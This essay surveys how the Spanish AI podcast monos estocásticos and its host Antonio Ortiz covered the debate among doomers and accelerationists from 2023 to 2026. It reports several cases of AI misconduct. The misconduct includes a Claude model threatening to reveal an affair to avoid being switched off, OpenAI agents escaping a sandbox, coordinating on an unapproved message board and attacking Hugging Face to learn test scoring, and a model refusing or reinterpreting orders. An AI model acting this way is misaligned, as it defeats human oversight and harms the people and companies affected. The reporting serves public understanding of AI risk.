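# Antonio Ortiz and Monos Estocásticos on AI existential risk, doomers and accelerationists

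## Who is Antonio Ortiz, and who are the doomers and accelerationists?

Antonio Ortiz is a Spanish technology writer. Since January 2023 he and the journalist Matías S. Zavia have presented *monos estocásticos* ("stochastic monkeys"), a weekly podcast in Spanish about artificial intelligence. The podcast covers existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People who think such a catastrophe is likely are called doomers, often mockingly. Their loudest opponents, the accelerationists, want AI developed as fast as possible. The dispute is mostly American and mostly in English, and Ortiz and Zavia discuss it for a Spanish audience with many jokes.

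### Ortiz's career

Ortiz came to AI from publishing. Biographical notes usually present him as a computer engineer who helped found Xataka, a technology news site, and Weblogs SL, the company behind it. The evidence for this is thin. Julio Alonso, in *About me*, last updated in March 2018, calls himself the founder and chief executive of Weblogs SL and does not mention Ortiz. me.sh's *Antonio Ortiz Medina* profile includes the engineering background and describes him as a creator and strategy director of digital media who now works as an AI analyst, writer and trainer, which would fit a founder. But the profile lists the FBI's news page among his career highlights, which suggests that software compiled it, so it is weak evidence.

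Xataka started in 2004 and has more than 29 million unique users a month, according to Xataka On, its English-language offshoot. Alonso dates the company behind it to 2005, and by 2018 he counted over 30 publications and an editorial team of more than 250. Xataka now belongs to the media group Webedia. It covers gadgets, science and the internet for a mass audience, whereas the argument that AI could cause human extinction was first developed in research laboratories and online forums.

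Ortiz also writes *Error500*, a newsletter that Reletter lists as twice-weekly. His motto there is "No sabemos gran cosa, vamos saliendo del paso", roughly "we don't know much, we're muddling through". Issues from 2026 cover camera glasses, a newspaper columnist he suspects of writing with Claude (Anthropic's AI model), and Anthropic's plan to put an invisible watermark in Claude's text. In another issue, he writes that he is handing more and more of his tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision.

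### The podcast

Pod Engine's *monos estocásticos* page dates the first episode to 15 January 2023 and lists 190 episodes as of 5 November 2026. The hosts present the show from Málaga, and a new episode comes out each Thursday. Episodes run for an hour to an hour and a half and mix the week's news with fixed segments such as "Puerta Grande o Enfermería". That name is a bullfighting phrase for the two ways a matador may leave the ring, through the main gate in triumph or by way of the infirmary.

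The size of the podcast's audience is unclear. Pod Engine records 206 Spotify ratings, averaging 4.5 out of 5, and about 166,000 YouTube views up to July 2025, but both figures are only loose proxies. The podcast has some standing outside technology circles. The programme for an intellectual-property congress in March 2024, published on the legal-conference site Eventos Jurídicos, listed a live recording in which the hosts would interview the speakers. The podcast's sponsors include a ham shop and the chip maker Nvidia, which supports a segment on running free AI models on the listener's own computer. Because Nvidia profits from AI's growth, its sponsorship is a reason to look closely at what the hosts say about the industry, but it isn't evidence that the money shapes their opinions.

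The name *Monos Estocásticos* is a joke about language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, likened a language model to a parrot that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The hosts' own description, reproduced on Podnews' *monos estocásticos* page, borrows that definition almost word for word to present them as the monkeys who stitch words together, but omits the clause about meaning, which made the original a criticism.

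### Titles, show notes and transcripts

A podcast like monos estocásticos is awkward evidence for anyone's opinions, because its titles are written to amuse. The title of episode 5×14 (season five, episode fourteen), from November 2026, begins *Una IA demuestra la hipótesis de Riemann*, "An AI proves the Riemann hypothesis". This is real news about one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the title then continues with Jensen Huang of Nvidia removing his body hair in the video game GTA VI. Even the serious half is imprecise, since the chapter list credits the proof to a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude.

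Episode titles also change, so the only safe way to identify an episode is by its number and date. Monos Estocásticos episode 5×10, which Pod Engine dates to 29 October 2026, has two titles. One begins *¿P = NP?* and goes on to mention a mathematical result from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a joke about taking up smoking. The other begins *Nada es seguro por culpa de la IA*, "Nothing is safe because of AI", and adds that the person telling us so makes and sells AI for a living. The two versions share a number and a subtitle, but one runs for 67 minutes and the other for 78, so the audio may have changed as well. It is not known which title came first.

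The second title summarizes what may be called the marketing argument, the claim that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe also advertise how powerful their products are. The title may not reflect Ortiz's own view, since either host could have written it and it may have been chosen because it was funny.

Show notes, meaning the published summary and chapter list, are more reliable, but they establish only that a subject came up, not what anyone said about it. Their wording can also mislead. In the notes for *Claude trae un avance criptográfico clave* (monos estocásticos, episode 5×15, 3 December 2026), a chapter heading states as fact that Claude sabotages tasks, while the summary a few lines below refers to accusations that it does.

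The remaining sources are the transcripts, where remarks can be read in context. Near the start of episode 5×15, Ortiz remarks that the media now dwell a good deal on the dangers and the most negative sides of AI. He is setting up a joke about Belgian scientists who have used AI to make alcohol-free beer taste like the real thing. If they can do the same with chips and mayonnaise, he says, that would probably be the best invention since Ozempic. Quoted alone, the remark about the media would look like impatience with doomers. He may well think the coverage is too gloomy, but the remark doesn't establish that.

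Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which contains errors such as "los Zempick" for Ozempic. Some speaker labels also seem to be wrong. One line under Zavia's name opens with "Mati", which is what Ortiz calls him, so the software either misheard a similar-sounding phrase or gave Ortiz's words to Zavia. Zavia's opinions don't show what Ortiz thinks, so a mislabeled quotation could misrepresent Ortiz's views. The best evidence is a passage in which Ortiz argues a point at some length, or something he wrote in Error500.

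### Doomers, accelerationists and effective altruists

A 2024 column in the British magazine Prospect described the two camps after OpenAI's board had removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he had returned days later. It presented the affair as a collision between doomers on the board and accelerationists outside it, and defined doomers as people who believe that AI *could* destroy humanity. By that definition, even someone who puts the chance at two per cent counts as a doomer. The word ordinarily implies that disaster is likely, and this narrower sense is worth keeping because many people want precautions against an outcome they do not expect.

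Accelerationists argue on moral grounds that if AI will bring cures and scientific discoveries, every year of delay means more deaths, and whoever causes the delay is partly to blame. The movement's online wing calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped create the early web browsers Mosaic and Netscape, made the case forcefully in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Prospect quotes him accusing the advocates of "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", among others, of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering. The argument about deaths from delay assumes that humanity will survive fast development. If there is a serious chance that fast development kills everyone, the same concern for future generations is a reason to slow down.

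Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. It has funded much of the work on AI risk and overlaps with the doomers, though people often confuse the two. One strand of EA, longtermism, holds that we have duties to people who will live in the distant future. According to Prospect's summary, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill reasons from this that even a small chance of AI destroying those generations deserves as much priority as climate change. Someone can accept this argument and still think extinction improbable. The movement's reputation has suffered because Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor, defrauded the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

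The Prospect column sides with critics who distrust both camps, among them Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven related ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they see behind much of the talk about AI's future. These critics think the grand scenarios draw attention away from harm that AI already does, for instance when biased systems help decide criminal cases or welfare claims. Gebru also co-wrote the parrots paper, so the podcast's name is a joke borrowed from people who belong to neither side of the extinction dispute, though using it doesn't commit the hosts to their views.

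### Yudkowsky, Hinton and LeCun

Three names stand for most of the range of opinion among specialists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a doomer in the full sense of the word. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. They want an international ban on building it, a much stronger measure than the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

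Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that underlies modern AI, and he signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has put the chance of human extinction within about thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, and in 2025 he proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to protect people. His tone has not softened. According to the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel y "padre" de la IA* (Jorge, 2026), he says that if human history were a day, we would probably be in its last second.

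Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, thinks the fear is misplaced. He believes that language models are a dead end in the pursuit of human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build their replacements with goals and limits that keep them under control. In November 2025, as he was preparing to leave Meta to start his own company, he accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get freely available models regulated out of existence. The Riemann proof a year later makes his claim about language models harder to defend, but has little bearing on his claim about control.

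### The case for extinction risk and the reply to it

The core argument does not assume that the AI is malicious. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing out its goals line by line, so they cannot be sure which goals the training has produced. Making those goals match what people intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has a dependable solution. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system whose goals are slightly wrong has reason to resist correction. If its abilities were far beyond ours, it would succeed, and people would die as a side effect. Prospect's version, in which an AI decides to eliminate humanity for power or for the sake of the environment, makes the idea sound more like a film plot than it is.

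Critics usually reply that the last steps of the argument do not follow. They say that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, that new systems arrive gradually enough for people to find and fix faults, and that the danger that deserves attention is human. In September 2026, a month of new extinction warnings, Cristian Canton, formerly of Meta and now head of AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, told del Castillo (2026), in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, that AI is not going to kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Richard Socher goes further in Bejerano (2026), *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*, and says there is no path by which AI ends humanity. Socher has a commercial interest in being right, because he runs Recursive and specialises in AI that improves itself, just as companies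 that issue warnings have, according to the marketing argument, a commercial interest in being feared. His claim is also harder to defend than Canton's, because it has to exclude every route to extinction, including those nobody has thought of, while Canton can be right about misuse even if loss of control is also a danger. Much of the disagreement then depends on whether people could still correct the first serious failure of a very capable system. Yudkowsky thinks they could not, and LeCun expects engineers to have dealt with the problem long before.

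## How did Ortiz and the podcast treat the warnings and the rival camps from 2023 to 2025?

Little is known about what Ortiz thought of the doomers and the accelerationists in these years. Monos estocásticos, a weekly podcast about AI, was already running when the pause letter, the extinction statement and the crisis at OpenAI made the news in 2023, so it very likely discussed them. But no quotation from Ortiz or Zavia about any of the three has turned up, from the podcast or Ortiz's own writing. Pod Engine has transcripts of more than half the episodes, but only paying customers can read them in full. The remaining evidence is a handful of chapter headings from late 2024 and autumn 2025 about later rounds of the same disputes.

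### The pause letter

The podcast was about ten weeks old when the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on existential risk, published an open letter at the end of March 2023. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, though other AI work could continue. It argued that the laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or control, and that they should use the pause to agree on safety rules for outside experts to check. If the companies refused, it said, governments should impose the pause. The Revista de la Universidad de México described the pause as time for the law to adapt.

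The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun. On 30 March, Alvy (2023) reported in *Una carta abierta pide que se pausen los experimentos con nuevos sistemas*, a post on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, that more than a thousand people had signed. By late May the total had passed 27,000, according to Carmona (2023) in *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*. There is reason to doubt Musk's motives, because he had registered his own AI company in March and stood to gain if OpenAI paused, but Bengio had no such company and made the same request.

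Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too little, while LeCun rejected its premise. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper from which the podcast had adapted its name, as evidence that AI posed profound risks. The paper's authors replied within days that the letter had misused their work, which was about harm from AI already in use. But the letter also asked for independent audits and for legal liability when AI causes harm, and both would help against the harms the authors cared about.

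In *La pausa de la inteligencia artificial es una buena idea*, Enrique Dans (2026), a Spanish business-school professor and technology blogger, looks back on three years with no moratorium, no slowdown and nothing close to an international agreement. He thinks a pause is a good idea but will never happen. Competing companies and countries each have a reason to carry on if they expect the others to, so a voluntary pause needs a degree of trust that did not exist in 2023.

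### Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Dans remembers his warning as a call to consider a moratorium, but Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and a few days after leaving he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He wanted researchers to work much harder on keeping AI under control while development continued. People can share the doomers' fear and still reject a pause, their best-known remedy, so it is risky to infer someone's view on extinction from their view on the pause.

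The extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, followed on 30 May. It was a single sentence calling for the risk to be ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no reasons and proposed no measures, so people who disagreed about the pause could all sign it. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed, according to Sánchez (2023), in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems.

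*Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, from IIEc-UNAM, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the statement brought into the open fears that many people inside the industry already had. It also summarises the sceptics' answer that AI was still too immature to threaten humanity's existence, and the reply that AI had already overtaken people in some areas and would soon do so in others. That reply doesn't settle much, because a system can beat people at many tasks and still be easy to switch off. The doomers also need their argument that a very capable system would resist correction.

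Altman was an obvious target for the marketing argument because he was warning about a product he sold. He also wanted governments to regulate advanced AI, and critics suspected that new rules would burden an established company less than its smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable about Altman, but it fits Hinton poorly, because he had just given up his position at Google.

### The OpenAI board crisis

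On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman had his job back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter against it. He lost his seat on the board, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism.

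The affair made the rival camps famous outside Silicon Valley. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes a version of the story similar to Prospect's, but with effective altruists in place of the doomers. It is more careful than Prospect, attributing the story to "some" people and the framing to the media. That caution was justified. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about two days during the crisis, denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors, who learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. Beliefs about extinction may have made some directors quicker to distrust Altman, but the public evidence points mainly to a quarrel about honesty.

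Accelerationists and investors still drew a lesson about EA. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, complained that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI for the world. The directors' defenders could answer that OpenAI's rules required the board to put humanity ahead of investors, and that this duty included dismissing a chief executive it could not trust. They could also point out that the board, which OpenAI had set up to restrain the company if necessary, gave way in less than a week once employees and investors turned against it.

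### Chapter headings from 2024 and 2025

Sutskever reappears a year later in the show notes for a November 2024 episode about AI hitting a wall. One chapter covers the return of hype about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), and another covers Sutskever having "stopped believing". That month, Sutskever had told Reuters that the gains from training ever-larger models on more data had levelled off. He was by then running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, so he had plainly not given up on superintelligence. The notes do not show whether Ortiz thought the wall was real, or whether he thought it made the doomers' fears less urgent.

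The clearest sign that the podcast discussed existential risk before 2026 is an episode listed by Rephonic, a podcast directory. The listing is undated, but an early chapter on a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI places the episode around 30 October 2025. A later chapter, more than eleven minutes long, is titled "Poner puertas a la superinteligencia" ("putting gates on superintelligence"). It was probably about a statement published on 22 October, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio both signed. The ban was a much larger demand than the six-month pause the institute called for in 2023, because it had no end date and might become permanent.

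The heading plays on the Spanish idiom "poner puertas al campo" (to put gates on open country), which means trying to restrain something that can't be restrained. This suggests that a ban would not work, though the heading may be only a joke. Even if Ortiz did think a ban was hopeless, he might have regretted that, as Dans does about the pause.

The next chapter, "Algo va a pasar en septiembre de 2026" ("something is going to happen in September 2026"), lasts between five and six minutes. The title probably refers to OpenAI's target, announced that same week, of having an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026. The target matters to the extinction dispute because many doomers expect AI to become uncontrollable once it can improve itself faster than people can check the results. The hosts then moved on to Magnific, an image tool praised in its chapter heading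 with a mild swear word.

Other mentions of risk in the show notes don't concern extinction. The notes for another episode from that autumn, about OpenAI's Atlas browser and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, advertise advice on using the new tools "sin riesgos... y sin humo" (without risks and without hype). Those risks come from letting an AI system act inside a browser. Yudkowsky and Soares had published their book only weeks before, in September 2025, but there is no known comment on it by Ortiz or Zavia from that year.

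## How did they respond to the incidents and extinction warnings of 2026?

In July 2026 an AI agent escaped a closed security test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

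After the incident, the loss of human control went from being a topic in single chapters of Monos Estocásticos to appearing in the titles of whole episodes. The hosts' coverage changed, but it is much harder to tell whether their opinions did too. Ortiz's only long argument on a related subject in 2026 appeared in May, two months before the incident.

### A disobedient model and a blackmailing one

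In April the hosts treated a model's disobedience as a product fault. StationLM's *OpenAI tiene un arma inesperada para acabar con Anthropic* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the 23 April episode, in which they discuss Claude Opus 4.7, a new version of Anthropic's model that decided for itself how long to reason before answering. One host complains that users can no longer force it to think harder and that it sometimes refuses or reinterprets orders. The transcript has no speaker labels, but he is almost certainly Ortiz, because he then asks Matías for an opinion. He wonders whether this behaviour is a good idea or whether Anthropic is getting carried away with an AI it tends to treat as a person. The reply is that a model that obeys every instruction is like an intern with no personality, whereas a senior colleague will tell you when you are talking nonsense.

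The hosts see a chatbot that stops work early as a pedantic colleague, which is about right, though a doomer might see a small case of the alignment problem. The description would be odd for a system that can get into another company's computers, and three months later they had such a system to discuss.

The episode's title refers to a remark by an anonymous OpenAI executive, quoted in a New Yorker investigation. According to StationLM's summary, the executive spoke of building portals to summon extraterrestrials, and the title calls them OpenAI's secret weapon against Anthropic. The summary also attributes to Altman the idea that spreading fear is the best way to leave AI's power in very few hands. It seems to be machine-written and calls Opus 4.7 "Claude 3.5 Opus", so it may misreport Altman too. If it is roughly right, listeners heard a version of the marketing argument in which frightening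 people brings power instead of sales. It is unknown whether the hosts agreed with it.

Ortiz took resistance to human control more seriously in mid-May, in the Error500 post *Claude es chantajista porque el mundo le hizo así* ("Claude is a blackmailer because the world made it that way"). It revisits an experiment from the year before, in which Anthropic's researchers put Claude Opus 4 in an invented situation where it was about to be switched off and knew that an engineer was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of attempts. Ortiz stresses that these were extreme laboratory conditions.

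Anthropic considered two explanations. One was badly chosen rewards in the later stage of training, when people reward the model for good answers. Ortiz explains that rewarding a result and leaving the model to find its own way there lets the end justify the means. He adds that the podcast covered this root of the alignment problem at length years earlier. The other explanation, which Anthropic settled on, was that Claude had already learned the behaviour from an internet full of stories in which AIs scheme, protect themselves and betray their makers, and that it continued the story when researchers put it in a scene from one.

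Ortiz connects this with what the researcher Alex Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment, the idea that text predicting evil AI can help produce it. Ortiz describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the claim that an AI called Pangolin speaks German. When they told the model it was Pangolin, it answered in German. Correcting Claude's behaviour took about a year. Showing it correct behaviour in similar scenes barely helped, but answers that included the moral reasoning behind the right decision worked much better. Anthropic combined these answers with documents about Claude's principles and short stories about well-behaved AIs.

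Why Claude resorted to blackmail matters a lot to the extinction dispute. Doomers argue that nearly any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. If Claude was acting on that reason, better stories might only hide the problem, and a more capable model could find the reason again. If it was copying fiction, better stories do fix the problem. Anthropic's success favours the fiction explanation for this model and this test, but it is weak evidence about a system clever enough to work out for itself what it gains by staying on.

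Ortiz writes that he finished Anthropic's document "algo reconfortado" (somewhat reassured), although he thinks the problem also sheds light on other worrying scenarios. He calls the Terminator story a very successful apocalyptic meme, and he expects good laboratories to cope with people writing about dangerous robots instead of asking them to stop. He also worries that models trained on the same high-quality texts will converge on the same centre-left worldview, making culture less varied.

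### "It is time to slow AI down"

The title of the podcast's last episode of the season, 4×50, begins with the doomers' best-known remedy, "Es el momento de desacelerar la IA" ("It is time to slow AI down"). The rest of the title is a joke in which ChatGPT escapes from its sandbox, the closed environment that testers use, and starts watching the shopping channel. In the subtitle, Altman explains that we are in the singularity, the point at which AI progress supposedly becomes too fast for people to follow.

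The form of the title suggests a joke, like many of the podcast's titles. The next episode, published on 27 August, is called *OpenAI y Anthropic están perdiendo la carrera de la IA* ("OpenAI and Anthropic are losing the AI race"), and the race turns out to be to reserve a sun lounger in Benidorm. The opening line of 4×50 may also echo somebody else's demand, just as the subtitle passes on Altman's claim. No known remark by either host supports reading it as a sincere appeal. People can mean what they joke about, but this title is not enough evidence that Ortiz supports a slowdown.

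The show notes for 27 August list watermarks, model prices, advertising in ChatGPT and a new OpenAI chip, but not the incident. Monos Estocásticos returned to it a week later in *Rebelión en OpenAI* (episode 5×2, 3 September), which lasts an hour and forty minutes. The title goes on to say that "we" have overlooked the biggest coordinated plot in the history of AI, and the subtitle promises a thorough discussion. One chapter is called "El incidente, episodio 3", which suggests that the hosts had already covered the story twice. The rest of the heading refers to a "cult" of poisoned agents. The hosts put "cult" in quotation marks, either because they were borrowing the word or to distance themselves from it.

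The admission that "we" overlooked something may be sincere. Scientific American described one agent going rogue, whereas METR, in August, described hundreds acting together. If the hosts had seen METR's findings by then, the title could mean that they and the press had underestimated the story.

"Plot" fits those findings better than "rebellion" does. The agents communicated and many of them took part in the same attack, but METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, which is closer to cheating in an exam than to an uprising. This hardly weakens the doomers' case, which never depended on malice. Talk of rebellion is misleading because it encourages people to look for hatred of humans and to relax when they find none.

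Another chapter of 5×2 is titled "La moda anti IA nos da la razón" ("the anti-AI fashion proves us right"). The title describes opposition to AI as both a fad and a vindication of the hosts. What they had been right about isn't stated, and people had plenty of reasons to dislike AI in 2026 that were unrelated to extinction.

### The September warnings

Within days, another warning came from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). According to MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI “could kill us all”* (2026), he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge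 amounts of text, so his own work had contributed to the race he was criticising. Ara's *An Anthropic engineer resigns due to fear of AI* (2026) reports his claim that the people behind the technology believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This claim is partly about what insiders think, and it doesn't specify how likely that outcome is.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the warning and put the risk above 10 per cent, over the next ten years according to MercoPress. MercoPress describes this as the risk of a catastrophe, which might leave most people alive, while Ara describes it as the risk of everyone dying. If Hubinger meant only a little above 10 per cent, he still thought disaster unlikely and is a doomer only in the broader sense of the word. Hinton's estimate for extinction was similar but covered about thirty years.

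The podcast's next episode, 5×3, came out around 10 September. Its title describes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, using the hosts' computer and bringing back AGI from the shopping site AliExpress. Neither the title nor the subtitle mentions Coxon, but the hosts may not have heard of him before recording. Nolan dates Coxon's post to Monday 7 September and Huamani (2026) dates it to Tuesday 8 September, while a garbled passage in the April transcript suggests that the hosts record on Tuesdays.

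On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown himself and agreed to have inspectors in his offices. Musk and Altman said yes within two hours, as Arjona (2026) told Spanish readers the next morning in *Date prisa lentamente*.

The title of episode 5×4, from about 17 September, begins "Frenar la IA antes de que aprenda a automejorarse" ("braking AI before it learns to improve itself") and goes on to mention real risks, leaps of faith and "frena tú primero" ("you brake first"). Calling the risks real concedes a good deal to the people giving the warnings. "Leaps of faith" is less clear. It could mean the step from an AI that improves itself to one that kills everybody, which critics of the doomers reject, or the trust each company would need that its rivals were really slowing down.

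"You brake first" describes the obstacle that had defeated the 2023 pause letter, which was that no company wanted to stop alone. Musk and Altman could agree with Amodei without giving anything up until somebody actually stopped. The subtitle, "La escalada del desescalado" (roughly "the escalation of the de-escalation"), seems to make fun of companies for trying to outdo one another in their readiness to slow down. The title and subtitle suggest that the hosts thought the danger was real and the promises doubtful, though some twenty words are weak evidence for that.

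Monos Estocásticos named a whole episode after slowing AI down, whereas a year earlier it had given the call for a ban on superintelligence a single chapter with a sceptical heading. One likely reason is that the heads of the AI companies were now asking for a slowdown themselves, while the 2025 demand had come from a campaign group. Episodes from both years include doubts about whether anybody can hold the technology back. Error500 has no known post on Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei's proposal, so Ortiz's own reaction to them is unknown.

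### A fourteen-dollar microphone

After that, the episode titles no longer mentioned the subject. Monos Estocásticos' *Instinct es el agente IA del momento* (episode 5×5, 24 September) is about an AI agent that helps the hosts make money and find a brand of ice cream. In the notes for *Claude Opus 5.5 es fantástico y trae una nueva era* (5×6, 1 October), the hosts are delighted with Anthropic's latest model, less than three weeks after the company's chief executive had asked for a slowdown. The chapters listed are mostly about new products, although the subtitle, "El gran desmadre de los agentes" (roughly "agents run wild"), sounds like a return to the July incident.

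Ortiz mentioned the loss of control two weeks later, in the opening minutes of monos estocásticos' *ANTHROPIC EN JAQUE* (5×8, 15 October). He said people had always predicted that AI would bring geopolitical struggles at the highest level and systems that surpass us, that we don't understand and that end up overthrowing us. He contrasted these predictions with that week's news about a man accused of bugging OpenAI's offices with a small audio recorder that cost 14 dollars on AliExpress. Everything, he said, was much more "prosaico" (prosaic) and "cutre" (shabby) than we had imagined. He drew the same contrast with elections, where people had feared deepfakes and legions of persuasive bots working for foreign powers, but Spain got an argument on the social network Bluesky about a photograph of Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the president of the Madrid region.

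This passage is the closest Ortiz is known to have come in 2026 to commenting aloud on an AI takeover. It grows out of a joke about a Peruvian politician called Hitler Mussolini, and its point is the distance between grand theories and daily life. He was not really arguing against the possibility of a takeover. As an argument it would be poor, because a shabby present doesn't rule out a later disaster, and the attack by hundreds of agents on another company in July was not shabby. The passage is good evidence that Ortiz likes to deflate large claims, but much weaker evidence that he thinks this one is false.

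### The marketing argument

Zavia responded to the microphone story by saying that OpenAI never wastes an opportunity for marketing, since the company had asked its own models to identify the device. Two weeks later, the same suspicion appeared in one of the two titles of monos estocásticos 5×10 (29 October), the one about nothing being safe. The AI seller in that title is probably Altman, because the subtitle credits him with a "bugpocalipsis", an apocalypse of software faults. The warning was about computer security, not extinction.

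Anthropic had met the same suspicion in the spring, when it delayed the release of its Claude Mythos model because of what hackers might do with it. La Nación's *La IA Mythos enciende alarmas* reported both alarm and scepticism, and pointed out that talking up the technology's abilities helps Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive to investors if it went public. By October Anthropic was going public, and the notes for 5×10 include a chapter on whether the company makes any money.

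The argument establishes a motive for the warning. A company that gains from frightening people might issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, and in that case the warning alone shouldn't persuade anyone that the danger is real or that it is false. A locksmith who tells you that your front door is easy to force may be trying to sell you a lock, but he may also be right, so it makes sense to check the door.

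Outsiders can test whether AI finds software faults that people have missed, and Hugging Face learned in July what OpenAI's agents could do. Nobody can run that kind of test for extinction, so the evidence depends more on specialists' judgement, and their motives matter more. But even if you ignore everyone who sells AI, you still have to answer Hinton and now Coxon, who called the employer he was leaving irresponsible, which does not promote the company. Suspicion of commercial motives has more force against Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Hubinger, who works there. Even in their case, a real slowdown would reduce the company's sales, unless it also kept rivals from catching up.

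The hosts seem to use the argument more narrowly than the title of 5×10 suggests. Zavia applied it to a microphone, and the title applied it to bugs. Neither host is known to have used it to dismiss a warning of extinction, and the September title referred to real risks. The notes for 5×10 also include a joke about optimistic believers in AGI, in an item on researchers who smoke because of their faith in it, presumably because they expect it to cure any illness smoking causes.

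Ortiz had argued almost the opposite in May. He opened his post on blackmail by thanking Anthropic for constantly publishing worrying discoveries about Claude. He thought this hurt the company, because most people read only the headline and mistake the part for the whole, but he also thought the reports made an informed debate possible. A supporter of the marketing argument could reply that the company wants frightening headlines. But Ortiz was praising technical documents, which describe experiments and usually give outsiders more detail to dispute than a chief executive's forecast does.

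### No cause for panic

By the end of November the podcast was covering other topics. The chapter list of monos estocásticos 5×14 (26 November) covers mathematics, video games, whether AIs have feelings and which professions will disappear. The word "miedo" (fear) appears in it once, in a heading about the fear of not getting enough done.

A week later, episode 5×15 covered rumours that AI had broken encryption. Anthropic had published new results on the mathematics behind it. The chapters in monos estocásticos' notes start with the rumours, explain public-key cryptography using a sudoku, and then address why "no hay motivo para el pánico" (there is no cause for panic). The hosts ended the episode with a song called "Se ha roto el cifrado" ("Encryption has been broken"). A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, largely agreed with the hosts. It concluded in its *Initial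 Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the new attack did not break the American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, though it expected the attack to improve.

The next chapter is "Anthropic, el hype y la pausa de 14 días", about a two-week pause in training the company's next model. Since the title mentions hype, the hosts probably asked whether the pause was publicity. That is a fair question because two weeks at one company is far less than the 2023 letter asked for, though the letter produced no pause.

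This episode also began with Ortiz's remark about the media dwelling on AI's dangers, which set up his joke about alcohol-free beer. Like the microphone story in October, it puts the grave danger first and the silly detail second. But he says the media do this "ahora" (now), so he had apparently noticed the coverage getting darker, which is unsurprising after the July attack and the September resignation.
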